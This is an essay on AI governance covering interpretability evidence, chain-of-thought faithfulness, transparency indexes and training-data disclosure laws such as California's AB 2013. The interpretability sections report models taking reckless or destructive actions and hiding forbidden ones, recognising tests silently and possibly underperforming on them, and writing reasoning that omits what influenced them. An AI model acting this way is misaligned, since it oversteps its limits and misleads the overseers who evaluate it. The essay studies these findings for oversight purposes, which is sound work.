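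The work is also laborious. Earlier researchers tested components by intervening on them one at a time. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that this becomes impractical with vast numbers of features, so many researchers now use quick approximations instead. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to label the features, which used to take people a great deal of time. Automation lets researchers examine more cases, but their evidence about one model then depends partly on labels produced by another.

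### Internal evidence in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic described interpretability as a high-risk, high-reward investment that might one day allow people to check whether a model is "worthy of our trust". The largest research teams have since chosen shorter-term goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by taking them apart. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

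One of the new tools, from Anthropic, translates a model's internal state into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They give the first copy an activation, which is a list of numbers recording the model's state at one moment, and train it to describe the activation in words. They give the second copy only the description and have it reconstruct the numbers. Since nobody knows what the activation means, they count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

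The obvious weakness of this scoring rule is that it rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, and doesn't directly reward them for being true or clear to a human reader. Even so, the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, and could reveal, for example, that a model had inferred a user's occupation from the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and AI agents with the tool were better at finding the hidden fault than agents without it. When the team used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they confirmed their main findings by other methods, and a regulator would be wise to require the same confirmation.

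*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes another technique, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. Researchers can read these concepts or change them. Gurnee and colleagues found that these concepts make up a small, privileged part of the model's activity, alongside much more automatic processing. The technique may therefore capture much of a model's deliberate reasoning but leave most of its computation unexplained.

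Anthropic now uses evidence from inside its models in its system cards. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, has sections on measuring whether the model recognises a test without saying so and on suppressing that recognition. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card's methods, lists internal features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time.

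When a model takes a forbidden action, it is useful for a regulator to know whether the model represented the action as forbidden, because the remedy depends on it. If it did not, the developer can correct the problem by giving the model clearer information about what it may do. That will not help much if the model already represents the action as forbidden and takes it anyway. Feature labels such as "guilt" still need caution, because people choose them after looking at what activates a feature, and the label does not prove that the model feels anything.

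By November, such findings were being reported as statistics. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness meant that the internal evidence linked the awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema's post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because the percentage alone doesn't show whether the model behaves better or worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

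Outsiders without the weights usually cannot repeat these measurements. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* observes that some of the card's headline results depend on internal testing frameworks and configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. It adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic reveals more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare. For now, a regulator reading a system card has to take most of the internal evidence on trust.

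### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read it without special tools, so it is a convenient source of evidence. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The addition example is one reason to doubt that it is always faithful.

Anthropic measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and faithful reasoning should have mentioned this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Claude's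 unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Further training on difficult tasks made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

Later measurements suggest that no single percentage can describe how often a model acknowledges outside influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A developer who tested only harmful hints could truthfully report that the model almost always acknowledged them, and still mislead regulators. *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but that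 comparison used only one type of hint.

Internal evidence can sometimes supply information that a model's written reasoning leaves out. A probe is a small program trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's activations. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes could predict whether a model would use a hint before the model had written anything. These predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the entire chain of reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did even better, and the text did not always include the information they detected.

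Asking models to report on their internal states has also given inconclusive results. In one kind of experiment, researchers insert the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated such experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy" because other factors could account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. Shiller adds that nobody outside the leading companies can directly test the models most likely to have such self-knowledge.

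Written reasoning is still worth collecting. When a model writes that it intends to break a rule, an investigator has good reason to look further. But reasoning that shows no such intention is poor evidence that the model had none, and Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Whether explanations help people

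A person has to read what each of these methods produces, and even an accurate explanation can fail to help them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Like the earlier credit score, it gave a fixed weight to each characteristic, such as the number of bathrooms. Some participants could see the whole calculation, and others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The model used either two characteristics or eight.

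Participants who saw the workings of the two-characteristic model were better at predicting what it would do, which supports part of Rudin's case. But they did not follow the model more closely when it was right, and they were worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. In one test, the model's price was far too high for an apartment with an unusual combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms, and participants who could see the calculation were less likely to notice the problem. The researchers suspect information overload, with participants paying less attention to the strange apartment because they were busy with the numbers.

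Explanations can also make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with advice from an AI system. Adding explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their joint performance with the AI.

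The participants were ordinary people doing short tasks, and an auditor with a week to study the same formula in a spreadsheet would probably make better use of it. Still, the results are evidence against the common policy shortcut of letting officials rely on an automated score as long as they can see how it works. A Wisconsin judge given Rudin's three rules might understand a prediction perfectly and still overlook the fact that makes it wrong for a particular defendant. An agency that wants its staff to catch errors should test them on cases where it knows the system is wrong.

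### What a regulator could rely on

Internal evidence is most convincing when it concerns a particular behaviour and when an experiment could have disproved it. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku used "Texas" as a step towards "Austin" meets both conditions. A developer could make a similar claim of more interest to a regulator, such as that a model recognised an action as forbidden during a specific incident. The regulator could ask whether the researchers finalised their labels before intervening, as Lindsey and colleagues did, whether a second method gave the same result, and whether someone outside the company had repeated the work.

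Certifying that a model is safe would require evidence about how it behaves in situations that nobody has examined. Tools that explain a quarter of the prompts their inventors try them on cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism in the rest. If a developer uses such tools and finds signs that its model knowingly broke a rule, a regulator has grounds to demand a correction. If the developer finds none, the model may be harmless or the tools may have missed the problem.

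## Transparency as a goal and as a working practice

Nobody can yet certify a model by looking inside it, so regulators, buyers and the public depend heavily on what its developer tells them. Few people object in principle to more disclosure. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a non-binding principle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls on everyone who builds or runs AI systems to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants the company to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". But nobody could tell from such statements whether a company had kept its word.

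### Seven questions

Before anyone can check a promise of transparency, someone has to specify who must disclose what, to whom, and in what form. They also have to specify what event triggers the disclosure, who checks it, and what happens after the check. The OECD principle covers about half of these points.

| Question | Answer in the OECD principle |
|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | "AI actors", with no division of duties between developer and deployer |
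| Which item? | Capabilities and limitations and, "where feasible and useful", the data and logic behind an output |
| To whom? | Stakeholders in general, and people whom an output affects |
| In what form? | Plain and easy to understand |
| At what event? | No answer |
| Who checks it? | No answer |
| What follows? | Affected people can challenge an output, but a silent developer faces no stated consequence |

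In the earlier loan example, the bank and the developer could both accept this principle and each maintain that the other owed the applicant an explanation. The OECD acknowledges that "transparency" has multiple meanings and adds that it does not generally extend to source code or datasets. Some vagueness is reasonable in a principle that has to suit many countries and every kind of system, but it becomes a problem when a company or government treats the principle as if it were already a rule. *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that the design of a governance regime determines who must disclose what, to whom and under what standard of evidence.

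Deciding who should disclose a piece of information can be hard because the developer may not have it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), part of a Stanford-led project that scores AI developers, reports the reasons companies gave for not disclosing some information. Sometimes they had the information but feared lawsuits or the loss of trade secrets. In other cases they had never collected it, or a cloud provider or customer held it. Requiring disclosure achieves little in those cases unless someone is also required to collect the information.

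Who receives the information matters just as much. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, chiefly assurance about accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts, so their figure is rough. The gap between users and builders is more reliable, and the researchers link it to builders' greater influence over what companies publish and in what form.

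### The meaning of "operational transparency"

The phrase "operational transparency" has no standard definition in AI governance. It is better known in service research, where Ryan Buell and Michael Norton used it in *The Labor Illusion* (2011) to mean showing customers the work a business is doing for them. In five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, they found that people could prefer a site that made them wait but showed its work over one that returned the same results immediately. Showing the work improved people's opinion of the service without improving the service. This should worry readers of AI documentation, because a long system card might likewise improve their opinion of a developer without reflecting any improvement in its systems.

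Engineers also use the word "transparency" in other ways. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) treats it largely as a set of records: an AI agent's goals and permissions when it starts, a log of its actions and of human interventions while it works, and an account of how the task ended. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), which reports the views of people who build systems of cooperating agents, distinguishes transparency for developers, for users and for governance. The first two mostly help people run and use the system, while the third lets an organisation justify its decisions to outsiders.

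Operational transparency here means routinely giving specified information to specified recipients when set events occur. Someone must check the information, and the disclosure must have consequences. An AI agent's logs can supply the information, but keeping good logs is not operational transparency if the company doesn't share them.

### How disclosure changes behaviour

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explained in *Full Disclosure* (2007) why some disclosure policies work and others produce paper that nobody reads. They describe an "action cycle":

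1. An organisation discloses information.
2. Its users notice the information, understand it and build it into a decision they already make.
3. Some of them choose differently as a result.
4. The organisation notices the change and connects it with the disclosure.
5. It improves its practices to win the users back.

The cycle can break at any step. The standard example of success is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have displayed a letter grade from the hygiene inspector since 1998. Diners see the grade at the door as they decide whether to eat there, which gives a restaurant with a C a reason to clean its kitchen. But the benefits are hard to prove. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that this result did not hold up with better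 data, partly because a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced.

With AI, the cycle in which users act on disclosures and developers respond works best when the user is a business or public agency choosing between suppliers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that some developers said they took part because customers had asked about transparency. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark that helps German public bodies compare language models, includes a "Transparency Matrix" that rates each developer's documentation. An agency that uses the matrix takes disclosure into account when choosing a model, and a developer that loses contracts over poor documentation has a reason to improve it.

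With the written warnings about COMPAS, the cycle breaks at a later stage. A Wisconsin judge who reads that the method is secret can give the score less weight, but Northpointe loses nothing unless the state stops buying the program. People affected by a decision often have even less leverage. CK, an Austrian customer turned down by a phone company, had not chosen the credit agency that scored her and could not switch to another. For people like her, a court or regulator has to apply the pressure that a paying customer otherwise would.

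### Why visibility may not be enough

The action cycle assumes that users can understand what they see. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenged that assumption in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. For example, people may see a system clearly but lack the power to change it, and disclosure may then only make them cynical. An organisation can also hide important facts among many trivial ones. Full visibility can expose vulnerable people to harm, and a description of a system that keeps changing soon goes out of date. Ananny and Crawford conclude that looking inside an algorithm is less useful than looking across the whole system of people, data and institutions it is part of.

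This is a convincing argument against publishing everything in the hope that it helps, and the two-neuron network described earlier is a small example of the same problem. The argument is weaker against narrow demands. For example, a banking regulator can use a lender's error rates by age group without examining the inside of the lender's model.

Joshua Kroll and six co-authors argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. Suppose a government allocates visas by a computerised lottery and publishes the code. Experts may be unable to predict everything the program will do from its code. Applicants also cannot tell whether officials ran that program or a different one, or whether they ran it five times and kept the result they liked.

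Kroll and colleagues propose an alternative that relies on cryptography. Before the lottery, officials publish a digital fingerprint of the program and of the starting number for its random draws. Nobody can reconstruct the program from the fingerprint, but if officials substituted another program, the fingerprint would no longer match. After the draw, they publish a mathematical proof that the original program produced each result. Applicants then know that officials followed one rule throughout, without having seen the rule.

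In Houston, SAS might have used such a method to prove that it scored every teacher with the same formula. That proof would have been worthwhile, but it would have addressed only part of the teachers' complaint, because they still would not have known whether the formula was any good or whether the data about their pupils were correct.

Kroll and colleagues also warn that publication can help tax cheats and others to game a system. Cynthia Rudin replies that gaming a well-designed system should do no harm, because people who want to raise their credit score, for example, would have to become more creditworthy. Her argument works for credit scores but not for every system, since a tax authority that published its rules for choosing audits would teach some people how to avoid an audit.

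Some scholars of European law warn against accepting companies' explanations in place of raw code and data, even though the raw material is hard to use. The company that writes an explanation usually has an interest in how it reads, and decides what to include. The recipient can't compare it with the original, which stays secret, and the company can say that it has done its duty. Public bodies have also offered explanations instead of access. Under pressure to open up, the European Central Bank maintained that transparency included structuring information so that the public could understand it, and resisted releasing the raw material. An explanation can also differ greatly from the system it describes, as with the doctored model that caused LIME to name an irrelevant input.

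These scholars are right about the danger, though most people would learn nothing from raw disclosure alone. The Court of Justice addressed both problems in CK's case by requiring a readable explanation for her and letting an authority or court see what the company wanted to keep secret. Journalists and researchers with access can also examine systems and explain them to the public, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS scores.

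### A test for meaningful disclosure

The action cycle and its critics suggest a fuller test of whether a disclosure is meaningful than the short definition given earlier. It has six conditions:

- It bears on a decision, such as whether to buy, approve, restrict or contest something.
- It is specific enough that it could turn out to be false.
- Someone independent has the access and skill to check it.
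- It arrives before the decision.
- The recipient can compare it with an earlier model, a rival's model or a fixed limit.
- The recipient has the expertise, time and power to act on it.

Lawmakers can easily overlook the need for someone to verify disclosures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) observes that inspectors can verify a food label, though with considerable work, whereas government agencies have "few if any AI experts" to verify a claim about training data. It advises against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify unless the law also creates a way to verify them. The advice is sound, because an unverifiable rule burdens honest companies while letting dishonest ones write whatever they like.

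An intermediary can often provide comparisons. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for instance, turns developers' lengthy model cards into trading cards so readers can compare models and notice what each developer has left out.

To see the test at work, take the sentence "We test our models for safety". It fails on almost every count. It does not identify the tests or the models, and it would be equally true if every test had gone badly. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a developer may release a new model, and is worried that criminals could use it to break into computer networks. A requirement that answers the seven questions might look like this:

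| Question | Answer in the requirement |
|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | The developer of the model |
| Which item? | How many of 200 set hacking tasks the model completed, with safeguards on and off |
| To whom? | The regulator in full, and the public in summary |
| In what form? | A standard table giving the model version, tools and number of attempts, next to the previous model's result and the agreed limit |
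| At what event? | Thirty days before release |
| Who checks it? | An evaluator chosen by the regulator, who repeats 40 of the tasks at random |
| What follows? | No release if the result exceeds the limit or the check contradicts it, until the developer fixes or explains the problem |

Say the limit is 80 of the 200 tasks with the safeguards on, and the developer reports 60. If the report is accurate, the model should complete about 12 of the evaluator's 40 tasks. If it can complete 100 of the 200, the evaluator should see about 20 successes. A result of 10 or 14 would be unremarkable, but 20 would be hard to attribute to chance. The regulator can therefore catch a serious misstatement by repeating a fifth of the work.

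This disclosure passes all six conditions, provided the regulator has staff who can read the table, but it would not prove that the model was safe. The 200 tasks may poorly represent what criminals attempt, the developer may have trained the model on similar tasks, or the model may detect the test and perform below its ability. The requirement also adds a month's delay and some expense, which would be hard to justify for a spam filter. It gives the regulator a definite claim and a way to catch a false one, and it gives the developer a reason to make the claim accurate.

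A published figure can be useful even if it falls short of this. Ritchie asks companies to start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, a number they already know. The figure would be specific and comparable, and companies could release it immediately. Someone would still need to check it, and some decision would need to depend on it.

### Measuring transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure how much developers disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build other products. The index began in 2023 and scores each company on 100 indicators, with one point for each item the company adequately discloses about its flagship model. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself and its use after release.

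For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of the index, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, seven of which submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator for every company, agreeing in 89.4% of cases and settling the rest by discussion. Companies had a chance to respond, and their clarifications and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points.

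| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 40.69 (often given as 40) | 95 |

IBM scored a record 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) takes this range as evidence that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Wan and colleagues also found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as much as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. They suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. The action cycle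 would predict this, and it means that IBM's choice to prioritise transparency was partly a response to its market.

Scores rose in 2024 partly because companies could add information they had never published before, which they did for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. The reports the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as much as those from companies, partly because outsiders cannot find what a company has never made public. The 17-point fall therefore reflects a harder test, a different group of companies and a real change in behaviour, and the averages alone do not show how much each contributed.

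Other evidence suggests that some of the decline is real. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, a figure that does not depend on the choice of indicators. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse. Some also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

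A more basic limit is that the Index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true or the practice is good. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) acknowledged from the start that points reward openness rather than responsible conduct, and that companies might try to game the scores. IBM earned a point for estimating that its model cost about $10 million to build, but the scoring includes no audit of its accounts. Confidential reports to a regulator or customer earn no points, so a company could fully meet the hacking requirement above and gain points only for the public summary.

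EleutherAI, a research group that develops openly available models, published a harsher critique in October 2023. It called the Index "mostly pay-to-win", since a large company could hire people to write a document for every indicator without changing anything important. It also objected that releasing a model's weights and training data, which it considered the heart of transparency, earned only three of the 100 points. The critics had links to BLOOM-Z, an open model that they thought the Index had marked unfairly, but their objection to rewarding paperwork was still a good one, and the 2025 edition partly meets it. A company used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", and now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

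Standardising disclosures has not removed the problem. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers, and almost every IBM disclosure followed their format. The shared format makes answers easier to compare, but a company that wanted only a high score would also have followed it.

The Index is also slow. The 2025 edition took a year and covered the models that companies considered their flagships in May. By the time it appeared in December, GPT-5 had replaced o3, the model on which OpenAI was scored. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes a faster method, in which language models collect and score public documents without the developer's cooperation. Wan and colleagues' own trial of an AI agent gives this idea some support. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that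 looked convincing, so experts had to check everything it found.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. A journal version by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) reports the 2025 results. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of model documents published up to the end of August 2026, uses 24 of the 2025 indicators. Wan and colleagues predicted that a new European requirement to publish a summary of training data would raise scores from 2026 onwards, but there are no new scores yet to test this.

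## What to disclose about training

Training data and computing power were among the four topics on which companies disclosed least in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.). Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data, including the main sources of each kind of data, what the developer paid for licensed material and the instructions it gave to the people who wrote or labelled examples. Nine more concern computing power and its environmental impact. Regulators, buyers and authors all want some of this information, but for different purposes, so a summary that satisfies one group can be useless to another.

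### What depends on the data

A model's training data influence what it knows and how it behaves, so a regulator needs to know what a developer removed before giving it credit for filtering out dangerous knowledge. Companies that buy AI hiring tools have a similar problem. A group that filed a court brief defending California's disclosure law argues in a Tech Policy Press commentary that these companies cannot judge their own legal exposure without some facts about how developers built the tools. The commentary mentions *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by hiring software.

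Disclosing the makeup of the training data would not settle whether a tool is fair. A developer can give extra weight to examples from an underrepresented group, so an unbalanced dataset may still produce a fair model. Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues conclude in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased one. A buyer worried about discrimination would learn more from test results.

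Copyright and privacy claims are different because they concern what the developer did with the data, regardless of how the model later behaves. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The case therefore depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books as well as how it used them.

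### Five levels of data disclosure

Shen and colleagues classify data disclosures by what the outsider receives.

| Level | What the developer provides | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Size, sources, types of content and processing | Do the data include any personal information? |
| Supply-chain description | How and from whom the developer got the data, under what licences, and who labelled them | Did the developer pay for licences, and what did it pay its data workers? |
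| Membership query | A yes or no for a particular document | Did the developer use my book? |
| Samples | Part of the data | Do the data represent the people who will use the system? |
| Full access | All the data | Any of these except the supply-chain questions, since a text does not show who was paid for it |

Suppose a novelist suspects that a developer trained a model on her book. She might find in a dataset description that the data include books and copyrighted material, which she had already guessed. A supply-chain description would help only if it listed her publisher or a pirate library known to hold her work.

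Samples would be little better. A random sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of a dataset that is in Polish to within about one percentage point. But if the dataset contains a billion documents, the chance that her book is in the sample is one in 100,000. She needs a membership query, and none of the laws that Shen and colleagues examined (the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013) requires a developer to answer one. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a policy's aim and the disclosures it requires the "specification gap".

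The disclosure gap also makes data quality harder to check. The AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, to be "sufficiently representative". Checking this takes a large random sample of the data or full access to it. The Act lets national authorities inspect these datasets, so the gap matters more for buyers and independent auditors than for regulators.

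A law that required membership queries would have to define membership, which is hard because the novel might be in the data as a complete copy, a translation, or a few paragraphs that reviewers quoted. A search for exact wording would miss the translation, whereas a looser search might return a match for every book discussed online. The novelist would also have to trust the answer, because nobody can verify it without access to the data.

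### California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and its first deadline was 1 January 2026. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires the developer of a generative AI system to post documentation about its training data before making the system, or a substantially modified version, available to Californians. It covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must include "a high-level summary of the datasets" and address 12 topics. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists them:

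- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them,
- how the data serve the system's purpose, what types of data there are, and how many data points,
- whether the data include copyrighted or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information,
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why,
- when it collected the data and first used them, and
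- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, for operating aircraft or for national defence. It makes no exception for small companies or for open-weight models.

The first versions of the bill were stricter. Shen and colleagues trace how legislators responded to industry objections about trade secrets and vague terms by replacing "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and letting developers give the number of data points as a general range. Legislators also narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI. Supporters had argued that Californians needed to know what data had gone into a product to make informed purchases, but each amendment reduced what a purchaser would learn.

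The postings show how little a developer can disclose. OpenAI's short document lists four broad sources: public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says that it tries to reduce the amount of personal information, that users can opt out, and that collection began around 2018. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and admits that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic's document is the most detailed of the three. In it, Anthropic tries to cover every topic in the law and describes how it acquired and processed its data. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

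Google's wording also fails the test for a meaningful disclosure, because a statement that data "may" include something cannot be false. It is unclear whether the wording satisfies AB 2013. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, notes that even "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" might be enough. ECJ, a Californian law firm, warns that a developer who obtained many datasets through a broker might name only the broker. ECJ says a single collective summary would arguably conflict with the law's text and purpose.

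AB 2013 names no enforcing agency and sets no penalties. The state's Attorney General could probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. A missing summary might bring a penalty of up to $2,500 if it counted as one violation, or up to $2.5 billion if it counted as one for each of a million users. A private citizen such as the novelist could also sue, but she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its data. Showing that it copied her book would not be enough. She could win restitution or a court order, but no penalty. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, according to Popular AI.

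### The lawsuit against AB 2013

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued to block the law at the end of 2025. It has since posted a summary of its own that names only broad groups of data. One of its arguments is that the law takes private property without compensation, because information about training data is a trade secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, finds some strength in this argument because the law also covers models released before its enactment, when developers had less reason to expect disclosure. But OpenAI and Anthropic complied by posting general statements. If the Attorney General accepts those, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would give away more.

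xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. American courts usually apply a lenient test when a government requires companies to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information" about their products. xAI wants a much stricter one, under which California would have to prove a compelling interest and a closely fitted rule. Sokhansanj warns that a victory on this point could threaten disclosure laws well beyond AI.

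In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That falls short of the likelihood of success that an injunction requires.

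xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, explains in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that it sided with California because it believes the First Amendment should help people obtain accurate product information. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. California's lawyers have answered xAI's complaints by stressing how little the law demands. This may be good strategy, but the reading of AB 2013 most likely to survive the challenge would also give the novelist the least information.

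### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a standard template for it in July 2025. The two laws require many of the same disclosures, but the template is more exact.

| | California's AB 2013 | The EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Up to the developer | A standard form |
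| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected, with a lower requirement for small companies |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders |
| Copyright | Whether the data include protected material | How the developer respects requests not to use a work |
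| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Which AI models generated it |
| Largest fine | $2,500 per violation, through another law | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The list of domains is the most useful addition. If a pirate library were among the largest sources, its address would appear, and the novelist could check whether the library held her book. But a small magazine that had published her stories would probably fall outside the top 10%. The template also has no place to name the rights holders a developer has licences from or to list individual works, so it narrows her search without closing the specification gap.

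New models have needed a training summary since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027, so a missing summary for an older model is not yet a breach. The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. The standard form should make it easier for researchers to compare companies than California's scattered web pages do.

### How far outsiders can check

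An outsider who has only a finished model can test some claims about its training data. The simplest test is to try to make the model reproduce a text. A model that recites three pages of a novel very probably trained on a copy. Failure to recite any of it is only weak evidence that the model didn't, because a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. Reciting a short passage is also ambiguous evidence. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed a text word for word without having trained on it, apparently by joining fragments of other texts.

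Membership inference is a more subtle method. Training makes the correct next fragment of a text more probable, so a model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it trained on than to similar text it did not. An inspector can compare the model's probabilities for the novel with its probabilities for comparable novels published after training ended. A fair comparison is hard to find, since a later novel may seem less predictable just because it mentions newer things. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Michael Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that such tests barely beat random guessing for most of the models and types of text it examined.

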